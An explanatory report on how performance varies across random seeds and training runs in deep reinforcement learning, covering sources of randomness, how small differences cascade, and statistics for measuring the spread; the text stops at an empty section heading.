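# Performance variance across random seeds in deep reinforcement learning: how it is measured and what reduces it

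## What is seed-to-seed variance, and why does it matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Training involves many random choices, and a single number, the seed, determines them. Seed-to-seed variance is the difference in results when someone trains the same agent several times and changes only the seed. It can be large enough that the same method succeeds with one seed and fails with another, so one training run, or even a handful, may be little evidence of how good the method is.

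### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a stock market. At each step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. Its rule for picking actions is called the policy. An episode is one complete sequence of steps, such as a game from start to finish, and its total reward is the episodic return. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, and its own actions influence the data it sees later (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

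A value function predicts how much reward will follow from a state, or from taking a given action in that state. Later rewards count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay. The function therefore estimates r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Many agents use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function used to evaluate the actor's choices.

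Three algorithms come up constantly in research on this subject.

- **DQN.** Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the deep Q-network to play video games from the screen image. One network estimates the value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a share of random moves that make it explore. It stores its experience in a memory, draws random batches from it, and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.
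- **PPO.** Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a method that collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then makes the actions that did better than the critic predicted more likely. A clipping rule removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set ratio, for instance 20%. The agent then collects a fresh batch with the new policy.
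- **SAC.** In soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced, the actor earns a bonus for randomness (entropy) on top of the reward, so that it keeps exploring. Like DQN, it learns from a memory of old experience. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, to counter a known bias towards optimism.

### What the seed sets

Computers produce "random" numbers from a formula that starts at the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. DQN uses this sequence to set the network's initial weights, choose random exploratory moves, and draw batches from memory. A seed usually also controls any chance elements in the environment, such as starting positions. The list differs for language models. In *DAGent* (2026), a paper on research agents, the seed sets the order of the training data and the starting weights of a small trainable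 add-on.

The configuration is everything the experimenter fixes in advance other than the seed (algorithm, network, settings, data), and a run is one complete training of one agent. With enough care, a configuration and a seed determine a run exactly. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a toolkit for training in the Gazebo robot simulator, reports that five runs of a hovering task with the same seed ended with identical network parameters. Five runs with different seeds had a mean episodic return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean.

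In many set-ups, the seed does not fully determine the result of a run, because it does not control for factors such as hardware differences. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained PPO agents to trade Taiwanese shares, and the financial returns of five runs with the same seed spanned 390 percentage points. The unit to count is therefore the run, even though people speak of "seeds".

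### Between runs, between episodes, within a run

A configuration's spread is how far apart the scores of its runs are. Two other kinds of variation get mixed up with it.

A trained agent's score varies from one episode to the next, even though the agent itself no longer changes. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents from ten seeds for each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then ran each agent for 100 episodes. In one case, all ten agents had similar score distributions, so anyone who sampled only a few episodes from each would have seen differences between seeds that did not exist. In Space Invaders, the pooled scores formed two peaks because the agents differed from one another. In Q\*bert, each agent trained with an algorithm named A2C had two peaks in its own scores, and the mean score, about 2,425, was among the least common.

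An agent's score also rises and falls during training, so the result depends on when it is measured. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They reported an average return of 2,421 and a maximum average return of 3,476 after 5,000 rounds of training, a gap large enough that reporting only the maximum would make an unsteady method look good.

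Simple arithmetic separates the spread between runs from the noise of testing. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is s, the standard deviation between episodes of one agent is e, and each agent plays n episodes. The variance of the agents' average scores is then

s² + e²/n

If e, the standard deviation of a single episode's score, is 100 points and each agent plays ten episodes, the average scores of equally good agents will have a standard deviation of about 32 points from testing noise alone. With 100 episodes, it drops to 10. As Clary and colleagues note, running extra episodes takes little compute compared with training extra agents. Fluctuations in performance within a training run need a different remedy, which is either to decide before training starts when to score the agent or to average its scores over a fixed final stretch of training.

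This check also matters for current systems. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three near-identical reinforcement learning runs of a language-model agent. Averages over whole sets of benchmarks agreed to within 2 percentage points, while single benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks moved by 2.7 to 5.3 points, mostly because of testing noise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) studies robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. Four seeds of one model, ACT, differed no more than chance in the testing would allow. Four seeds of another, SmolVLA, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts after the same 50 demonstrations. These agents really did differ, as some of them often failed to start the arm moving.

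### The ten-run split of 2017

In 2017, researchers commonly compared algorithms by averaging five or fewer runs of each. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that such averages can be very unreliable. They used TRPO to train ten agents on HalfCheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run, and changed only the seed between runs. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group, as a paper would when comparing two algorithms.

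The two average curves were clearly different, even though both groups of runs used the same algorithm and settings. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, meaning that a gap at least this large would be expected fewer than two times in a thousand if there were no real difference between the groups. If the curves had been labeled as two different algorithms, readers could easily have concluded that one was better.

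The experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the published curves show one of these splits. Islam and colleagues had reported the same HalfCheetah figures in an earlier workshop paper, whose stated aim was to test whether changing the seeds could make a baseline look significantly worse. Their matching split on Hopper did not give a significant difference (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). Both papers also describe practices that made the problem worse at the time. Some researchers reported only their best few runs, and several code libraries included a search for the best seed.

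That was nine years ago, and the field has since revised those algorithms and code, but the spread is still there. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. About 30% of the PPO runs failed on one task, swinging up a pendulum. On another, in which a simulated walker has to stand, PPO runs scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000. Haarnoja and colleagues had described SAC in 2018 as very stable, with very similar performance across seeds, based on five runs per task. With 100 runs, SAC was steadier than PPO, but its runs still varied. On the 21 tasks that allowed a fair comparison, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs averaged 20% of the scoring scale for SAC and 29% for PPO. The same gap never exceeded 5% for ordinary image classifiers, which learn from fixed labelled data.

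There is less evidence from language models, and it is mixed. *DAGent* reports standard deviations below 1.6 points across three seeds for its main results, and no seed reversed the ranking of its two training methods. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, with three seeds each, on a measure called behavioural dependence. Under one objective, behavioural dependence ranged from −0.070 to +0.110, so the sign of the effect depended on the seed, and results varied more between seeds than between objectives.

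### Scores for trading agents

For a trading agent, "return" can also mean the account's percentage gain or loss over a period, which this report calls the financial return. Researchers compute it on a test window, a period of market history not used in training. Five metrics appear in most of this literature.

Suppose an account starts the year at 100 and has quarterly returns of +10%, −10%, +5% and +5%. Its value goes to 110, 99, 103.95 and 109.15. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the risk-free rate (what safe government debt pays) is zero.

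| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | final value ÷ starting value − 1 | 109.15 ÷ 100 − 1 = 9.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | (mean return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns | 2.5% ÷ 7.5% = 0.33 |
| Sortino ratio | (mean return − risk-free rate) ÷ downside deviation | 2.5% ÷ 5% = 0.50 |
| Maximum drawdown | largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak | (110 − 99) ÷ 110 = 10% |
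| Calmar ratio | annual return ÷ maximum drawdown | 9.1% ÷ 10% = 0.91 |

The downside deviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the risk-free rate, with periods that had no shortfall counted as zero. Here it is √(10² ÷ 4) = 5. Large gains therefore don't count as risk in the Sortino ratio, as they do in the Sharpe ratio.

Conventions differ enough to matter when comparing papers. Published Sharpe and Sortino ratios are usually annualized by multiplying by the square root of the number of periods in a year, which doubles the quarterly values here to 0.67 and 1.0. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the standard deviation would lower the quarterly Sharpe ratio from 0.33 to 0.29.

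The Sharpe ratio does not measure the spread between seeds, because its standard deviation is calculated over time within one account. Ten agents can all have smooth accounts, yet their Sharpe ratios can be good or terrible depending on the seed. A fixed test window also hides testing noise. An agent that always makes the same decision in the same situation will earn exactly the same result every time one replays the window, so replaying it shows none of the variation seen across 100 Atari games, even though the window is only one draw of history.

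### Who bears the cost

Seed-to-seed variance first affects researchers, who can draw false conclusions from too few runs and need more computing time to avoid them. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) illustrates both problems. Its trading system, Agora, reached a Sharpe ratio of +1.87 in its only full run, while the strongest rival, a method based on PPO, reached +1.33. When the rival ran again with only the seed changed, it scored −3.06. That change of about 4.4 points was far larger than Agora's lead of about half a point. Agora's own variance is unknown, because a full run took about 60 hours of GPU time and 4,500 calls to a language model, and the budget did not allow a second. Tanaka and Mahmood complain more generally that the accepted remedy, many independent runs, prevents groups without much hardware from producing sound evidence.

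Variance poses a different problem for anyone who deploys a single trained agent, because that agent may perform much worse than the average over runs. Lin and colleagues trained 100 trading agents under an identical protocol and tested them on stock-market data from January 2025 to July 2026. The median agent gained 190%, while buying equal amounts of all the shares and holding them gained 240%. Both figures are inflated because the data include only companies that survived. Twenty-nine of the 100 agents beat that passive portfolio, and one gained 2,222%. Someone who had trained only one agent would have got one of these results without knowing how it compared with the rest. The risk is greater for agents that keep learning in the real world, because failed runs do damage during training.

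Training several agents and deploying the best one helps up to a point. Clary and colleagues warn that picking the top scorer favours agents whose scores vary a lot, and that the winning score overstates how well the agent will perform later. In a video game, the remedy is to test the winner on another hundred games, but a trading agent can't be tested on fresh data until new market data becomes available.

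## Where do the differences between runs come from?

Two runs of the same configuration diverge as soon as one random choice or rounding error differs. The first difference is often tiny, but training can greatly enlarge it because an agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from next.

### Where chance enters

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) identifies five sources of randomness that most deep reinforcement learning programs share. They enter DQN as follows.

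- The network's random initial weights fix the first value estimates, and so the actions the agent prefers before it has learned anything.
- Exploration makes every move random at the start of training, and the share of random moves falls to 10% or less over the first million frames of play.
- Each random batch from memory, or minibatch, pushes the weights in a slightly different direction.
- The environment may have chance elements. Atari games have none, so researchers often add "sticky actions": a quarter of the time, the game repeats the agent's previous action and ignores the new one.
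- A GPU, the processor that does the network's arithmetic, adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can change each time. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order affects the last digits. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Seeds control the first four sources but not the fifth. Nagarajan and colleagues removed all five by giving each random process its own seeded generator and switching the GPU to deterministic calculation. Repeated runs then produced identical weights. The same program still produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different GPU, operating system and library versions. Tanaka and Mahmood add a sixth source, delays in systems that learn in real time, which seeds also don't control.

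### How a small difference grows

Suppose two DQN agents are identical except for the last digit of one weight.

1. Their value estimates differ by a minute amount. In most states one action is clearly ahead, so both agents still choose the same one.
2. Eventually they reach a state where two actions have almost equal estimates, and there even a minute difference can reverse the choice.
3. The different action leads to a different next state. One agent returns the ball and the other misses it, and from then on they are playing different games.
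4. Each agent stores its own experience. Even if both draw the same positions from memory, they now find different contents there.
5. The updates push the weights apart by far more than the original rounding error. DQN also computes its learning targets from its own estimates, so the targets change too.
6. The new weights change more actions, and the cycle repeats.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. When GPU rounding was the only difference between their agents, tens of thousands of steps passed before it changed an action. With sticky actions, the agents had different experiences almost immediately. Sharing an exploration seed then helped little, because the agents made the same random moves in different situations.

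Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, lacks steps 3 and 4. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still gets the same next picture. The weights of two networks can still diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical networks diverge, though the effect faded rapidly as training went on. But the labels stay the same for every network, which helps explain why the image classifiers that Tanaka and Mahmood trained ended with such similar scores.

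### One source at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. They trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps, in six groups of five runs. One group had no randomness between runs, and each of the others varied a single source. They tested every agent on 100 episodes without exploratory moves. Except in the sticky-action group, all agents were tested from the same 100 starting positions, one per episode.

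| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | SD ÷ mean, final agents | SD ÷ mean, best agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPU rounding | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| Environment (sticky actions) | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% | 26.0% |

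With exact arithmetic, the GPU row would have no spread, so its entire 12% spread grew from rounding errors. In every group with a source of randomness, the spread started small and widened during training, as expected from the cascading effect.

The experiment can't reliably rank the sources. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five runs extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. That is 13 to 61 points for exploration and 28 to 136 for initial weights, and the difference between the two was not significant. The difference between initial weights and GPU rounding was significant at the lenient 0.1 level. The minibatch group's final spread was smaller than the rounding group's, which also looks like luck, because different minibatches disturb training much more than rounding does, and from the first update. Scoring each run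 by its best moment instead of its last tripled the minibatch group's relative spread, because one agent briefly scored over 200.

The environment group's spread is large relative to its mean mostly because sticky actions make the game much harder, which lowers the mean score. Measured in points, its spread is smaller than the spread from GPU rounding.

The percentages are also not shares of a total, because any one source can start the cascade. Removing initial weights as a source would not necessarily reduce the variation between runs by 44% while the other four sources remain.

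### Policies on the edge of failure

Even when the agent was fully deterministic and always started from the same position, its score changed sharply between consecutive tests, 250,000 training steps apart. Small changes in weights could evidently cause large changes in performance.

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used simulated walking robots to study how sensitive a policy's return is to changes in its weights. It defines the return landscape as the function R(θ) that gives the episodic return of a policy with weights θ. The simulator and policies were deterministic and the starting state was fixed, so only a change in the weights could change the return.

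One study took a saved policy, applied one ordinary training update computed from a random batch of data, and measured the new return. It repeated this 1,000 times from the same saved policy, using a different random batch each time. The study tested 600 policies from PPO, SAC and TD3 (an actor-critic method similar to SAC), with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten points in each run. For many policies, most updates did little harm, but up to roughly 10% of them cut the return to less than half its most common value.

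The failures were sudden. In one task, a simulated walker kept the same gait and earned reward at the same rate as its successful counterpart until a single misstep ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where falling does not end the episode, the failing agent got stuck and only sometimes recovered. Average return can hide this fragility. Two policies for the one-legged Hopper had similar returns, but one used a curved, sometimes faster gait that often failed after an update, while the other hopped upright and stayed steady.

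This explains abrupt changes within a run. To compare runs, Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of two policies in varying proportions. When both policies came from the same run, the blends usually performed well, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two. When the policies came from different runs, performance often collapsed at some proportions. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in its own family of behaviours. If so, a run's final score depends on which family it learned and how close to failure the last update left its policy.

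In a smaller check on four Atari games, the returns of PPO agents also varied widely after single updates, though the low scores did not form the distinctive tail seen in the walking tasks.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, suspect that training stays in such places because of the critic. Their hypothesis is that PPO makes erratic updates when the critic's estimates don't reflect how much returns vary. In four walking tasks, they measured how much returns varied after single PPO updates and whether the critic's estimates varied with them. Walker2D had a weak correlation between the two kinds of variation (0.20) and a standard deviation in returns of 799 points. HalfCheetah had a stronger correlation (0.74) and a smaller standard deviation (265), which fits the hypothesis. But Ant had a correlation of only 0.49 and the smallest standard deviation of all, 106. The evidence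 is inconclusive because it covers only four tasks, and they use different scoring scales.

The algorithm matters as well. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), researchers added increasing noise to the weights of trained policies until they failed at the task. Policies from evolution strategies, a method that learns by testing many randomly altered copies of a network, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as PPO policies, depending on the threshold for failure. The task also matters. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that chaotic systems have non-smooth return landscapes, which make ordinary gradient-based training unstable or inefficient.

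### When the training data is fixed

Besides the loop between policy and data, long episodes also seem to amplify small differences between policies. A walker takes up to 1,000 actions in a row, and one slightly wrong action can put it in a position from which the rest go wrong. Rahn and colleagues removed the loop by using behaviour cloning, in which a network is trained by supervised learning on fixed data to copy another agent's actions. The copies were about as likely as the TD3 originals to fail after one more update. Some may have inherited an unsteady gait from the agent they copied, so this is not a clean test of supervised learning in general.

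In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a network to predict the outcome of each action in a simulated moon lander, using a fixed set of 872 landings flown by people. A planner then used the predictions to choose actions. With the same seed, data and settings, one run on an RTX 3080 graphics card ended with an average return of −31.9, and one on an RTX 5090 ended with +157.6. One run on each card is too few to conclude that the older card caused the lower return. In a separate set of eight seeds, five runs collapsed, but none did when they used the same seeds on a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target.

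The prediction error on held-out data kept improving while the lander's performance collapsed. By the standards of a supervised learning benchmark, the run would have been a success. Classifiers may therefore seem steadier than agents partly because of how researchers score them. Each of a classifier's mistakes is counted separately, while an agent's score also reflects the consequences of each mistake.

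### Rounding differences in language models

The cascading effect also appears when reinforcement learning trains a language model. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. They used GRPO, which compares several of the model's answers to the same puzzle and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depended on solving the puzzle. They also tracked how often the model admitted failure when its answer was wrong, which did not affect the reward.

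In one experiment, the seed and the order of the puzzles stayed fixed, and only the way the GPU divided each batch of 32 answers changed. The GPU can process all 32 together, or work through smaller groups and add up the results. Every way of dividing the batch would give the same update in exact arithmetic, but one update computed in two ways from the same starting point differed by about 2%.

| Answers processed together | Rate of admitting failure | Puzzles solved |
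|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 51.9% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 83.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 78.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 84.8% | 36.5% |
| 32 | 64.4% | 32.7% |

Five exact repeats of one setting matched bit for bit, so no other uncontrolled source of randomness caused the differences. Switching from one Nvidia GPU model, the B200, to another, the H200, changed only the rounding, yet it moved the rate of admitting failure from 78.7% to 20.4%. Across 20 runs with different seeds and the same division of the batch, the rate ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, only slightly wider than the gap between the two GPUs.

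Runs could also diverge after the halfway point. In one test, ten copies of a run continued from the same complete state, saved halfway through, and differed only in the random draws used to generate later answers. They ended with rates between 11% and 88%, the widest range in eight such tests. The median standard deviation within a test was 10 percentage points. Across the 20 ordinary runs, the standard deviation grew from 6 points at step 15 to 14 at step 150 and 18.5 at step 300. A run's rank at the halfway point barely predicted its final rank.

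The share of puzzles solved varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points across those 20 runs. Feng and colleagues argue that the behaviours most likely to drift are those that training constrains only weakly. They tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." After training, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% when nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, but when a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. In small tests of three runs each, some other models, including a distilled version of Qwen, varied much less in admitting failure.

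### How much does the seed explain?

If rounding can matter as much as the seed, how much of the spread between runs does the seed cause? In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tried to measure this for a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites. They trained it to correct particular mistakes, using imitation and, on some tasks, reinforcement learning. For each of three tasks, they combined three separately collected batches of training data with eight seeds, which gave 24 runs per task. They scored each trained agent by how often it took the correct action on screenshots it had not seen in training.

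Squaring the standard deviations they report gives each source's approximate share of the variance.

| Task | Data batch | Seed | Test screenshots | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing an order | 16% | 8% | 23% | 53% |
| Click the right form field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click the "Remote" job filter | 48% | 10% | 7% | 34% |

The seed never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation between runs. The data batch mattered most on the hardest task, the job filter, though three batches give only a rough estimate of its effect. The model had collected all the batches before training began, so changes in its policy during training could not affect the data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent collects data as it learns, and the seed helps determine what data it collects.

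In a separate set of ten runs on the hardest task, the outcomes seemed to fall into two groups. About 40% of runs clicked the filter on roughly 9% of screenshots, and about 60% did so on roughly 80%. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for two groups is only suggestive. If there are two groups, hardly any runs are close to the average. Training one configuration twice without changing it gave 5% the first time and 86% the second. The paper's proposed explanation is that the original model almost never clicks the filter, so training has to build the habit from nearly nothing and sometimes fails. A second model, Fara-7B, learned the same click reliably.

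The small share of variance that Sahu and Pandey attribute to the seed shows that no seed was consistently good or bad across the data batches. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that changing the seed is never the main source of variance. If seed 1 succeeds with data batch A and fails with batch B, while seed 2 does the opposite, the seeds are equally good on average, so the analysis assigns the seed 0% of the variance. Yet with either batch, changing the seed changes whether the run succeeds. The analysis counts this as an interaction between seed and data. With only one run for each combination, it can't separate the interaction from GPU effects and other uncontrolled randomness, so both end up in the "unexplained" column. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own grid of five reward functions and five seeds.

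The term "seed variance" is misleading if it suggests that the seed is the cause, so "run-to-run variance" is more accurate. Changing the GPU or the way it divides a batch also produces a different run, and the resulting spread can be just as wide as the spread from changing the seed. Fixing the seed can make a result repeatable on one machine, which helps with debugging, but it does not make the method less variable. A seed that did well may not do well again on other hardware or other data.

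The name can also lead researchers to leave out part of the spread. On the job-filter task, Sahu and Pandey found a standard deviation of 0.18 when they drew different samples from a single batch of data, and 0.36 when they collected fresh batches. None of the 24 single-batch runs scored below 10%, but three of the ten fresh-batch runs did.

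## How should the spread between runs be measured?

Researchers usually measure spread with the standard deviation (SD). It summarises scores well when they cluster around their average, but a reinforcement learning agent's runs often split into successes and failures, with almost no scores in between. Whether a reader notices the failures then depends on the choice of statistic.

### Ten runs, three of them failures

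Suppose ten runs of one configuration end with these scores out of 100:

4, 6, 10, 78, 80, 82, 83, 84, 86, 87

The mean is 60, although no run scored anywhere near 60. The median is 81.

| Statistic | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | square root of the average squared distance from the mean (dividing by n − 1) | 36.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | SD ÷ mean | 62% |
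| Interquartile range | 75th percentile − 25th percentile | 83.8 − 27.0 = 56.8 |
| 5th to 95th percentile range | 95th percentile − 5th percentile | 86.6 − 4.9 = 81.7 |
| Conditional value at risk (worst 20%) | mean of the two lowest scores | 5.0 |

One SD either side of the mean gives a band from 23 to 97, which contains none of the three failures and extends ten points above the best run. The same thing happens whenever runs form two tight clusters and fewer than half of them fail. If successes score 1, failures score 0 and a share p of runs fails, the mean is 1 − p and the SD is √(p(1 − p)), so the bottom of the band stays above 0 for every p below one half. These ten runs also have the same mean and SD as a set in which five runs score 25 and five score 95, even though no run in that set fails completely.

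The interquartile range ignores the top and bottom quarters of the runs, so it is very sensitive to whether more than a quarter of them fail. If the run that scored 10 had scored 79 instead, the interquartile range would fall from 57 to 5.5, even though two of the ten runs would still be useless. The SD would fall only from 37 to 33.

The 5th to 95th percentile range covers both clusters but does not show how many runs are in each. It would be about as wide with six failures as with three. The median distinguishes these cases, because it would drop from 81 with three failures to around 10 with six.

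Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean score of a chosen fraction of the worst runs, so it does not measure spread. A configuration whose runs all score exactly 5 has no spread, yet it has the same CVaR as one whose scores vary widely but whose worst runs average 5. CVaR is useful to someone who would have to use a bad run and wants to know how bad it would be.

### Confidence intervals answer another question

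Many papers report a standard error or a confidence interval alongside the mean, both of which show how precisely the runs estimate it. The standard error is the SD divided by √n, here 36.9 ÷ √10 = 11.7, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 34 to 86.

With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 58 to 62, but the SD would still be 35 and 30% of the runs would still fail. A consistent method tested with few runs can therefore have a wider interval than an erratic method tested with many. For example, five runs with an SD of only 5 give an interval of about ±6, compared with about ±2 for the 1,000 erratic runs. In plots of 100 runs per task, Tanaka and Mahmood found that bands of one standard error were mostly too thin to see, even for algorithms whose runs differed widely.

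### Real differences and testing noise

A run's score is itself an estimate, so part of any measured spread comes from testing. The law of total variance separates the two parts. If A is the agent that a run produces and Y is the score it gets when tested, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | A)] + Var(E[Y | A])

The first term is testing noise: how much one fixed agent's score varies from test to test, averaged over agents. The second is the variance of the agents' true average scores, which is the real spread between runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) derives the formula for a similar two-stage experiment and notes that the two terms add up exactly to the total variance. The expression s² + e²/n is the special case in which each agent plays n episodes.

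Averaging over K runs divides both parts by K, so the variance of the overall mean is (s² + e²/n)/K. Extra episodes therefore can't bring the variance below s²/K. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives the same formula for the variance of the mean in robot tests, where each seed produces a different task set-up instead of a newly trained agent.

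Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied this kind of split to small agents that search a grid for a red ball while seeing only the squares in front of them. There were 30 runs of agents with a memory network (an LSTM) and 30 of agents with a plain network (an MLP). Each trained agent attempted 64 test maps once, then repeated them three more times with its weights frozen and its actions randomly sampled again.

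| Measurement | Result | Share of variance between runs due to testing noise |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM success rate | mean 84.0%, SD 8.7 points | 16% |
| MLP success rate | mean 58.9%, SD 8.2 points | 37% |
| Whether an LSTM run "acquired" the task | 26 of 30 runs | 76% |

Removing the 37% noise share would lower the MLP's SD by only about a fifth, because the SD is the square root of the variance. Noise affects the "acquired" verdict much more. A run received this verdict if two consecutive checks during training reached a threshold of at least 75% success, so a little luck near the threshold could change the result. Replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. The 76% is a rough estimate, and the data are compatible with no real difference between runs.

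A high noise share can mean that the runs truly differed little, rather than that the tests were poor. When Reveron-Fonseca scored the MLP on its average success over all of training, 75% of the variance was noise, mainly because the runs had learned in almost the same way.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against treating the standard deviation between checkpoints of one run, or between test prompts, as the standard deviation between runs.

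The spread also reflects only what the experimenter allowed to vary. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained goal-reaching agents from fixed data in four phases, with five seeds per configuration. From the second phase on, every run continued from the same saved agent, and the seeds changed only the random batches and the choice of practice goals. This design suits a study of how settings affect continued training, but its run-to-run spread would leave out variation from initial weights and from the earlier phases.

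### Reliability within and across runs

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed metrics for three kinds of variation. For each kind, the paper measures dispersion with the interquartile range and risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR).

| Variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run, over time | interquartile range of the changes between consecutive checks, in a sliding window | mean of the worst drops from one check to the next; mean of the worst falls from the highest score so far |
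| Across runs | interquartile range between runs, after smoothing each learning curve | mean final score of the worst runs |
| Across repeated tests of one trained agent | interquartile range of its scores | mean of its worst scores |

The within-run metrics use changes in the score so that steady improvement does not count as instability. There are two measures of risk over time because an agent's score can fall in one sharp drop or in a long series of small declines.

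Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had similar median scores during training, but SAC was more reliable on every training metric. Once trained, both were relatively unreliable from one test to the next. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, had a higher median score than IQN, another DQN variant, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics. The Atari data had only five runs per game, so the interquartile range between those runs depends heavily on the middle three.

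To combine tasks, Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. This avoids comparing scores from different games, but it discards the size of the differences. An algorithm that is steadier than the others on every task gets the same rank whether it is slightly or much steadier.

### Tolerance intervals

Percentiles from a handful of runs are uncertain. A tolerance interval accounts for this by giving a range that, with a stated confidence, contains a stated share of all the runs the configuration could produce. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend tolerance intervals in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* because they make no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

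The calculation for a 90% share and 95% confidence works as follows.

1. Each run has a 10% chance of falling outside the middle 90% of the true distribution, so the number of runs outside it follows a binomial distribution.
2. Find the 5th percentile of that binomial distribution and call it ν. With 1,000 runs, one expects 100 outside, and ν is about 84.
3. Sort the runs and take the ones ν/2 places from each end. With 1,000 runs, these are about the 42nd lowest and the 42nd highest, slightly further out than the plain 5th and 95th percentiles.

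With few runs, the correction largely determines the interval. At 50 runs, ν is 2, and the interval extends from the worst run to the best. With fewer than 46 runs, even the full range doesn't qualify. With ten runs, that range covers only about 61% of possible runs at 95% confidence.

Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 50 times on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and drew tolerance intervals around the learning curves. They point out that these intervals, like the SD, approach a fixed width as runs are added instead of shrinking to zero. With 1,000 runs on the same task, the mean score was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and a smaller group of agents scored around −250.

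*Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) used tolerance intervals to compare agents that replayed old experience 1, 8 or 32 times as much per step. With more replay, the interval narrowed and its lower end rose. Seeing both ends helps because the interval can also narrow when the best runs get worse.

An interval's usefulness still depends on the score it describes. On Mountain Car, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the top, so an agent that gets stuck scores −200 if the experimenter ends episodes after 200 steps and −10,000 if the limit is 10,000. Patterson and colleagues tested the EQRC algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made the runs look better and much more alike because they cut off the worst scores.

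### A hundred runs on 59 tasks

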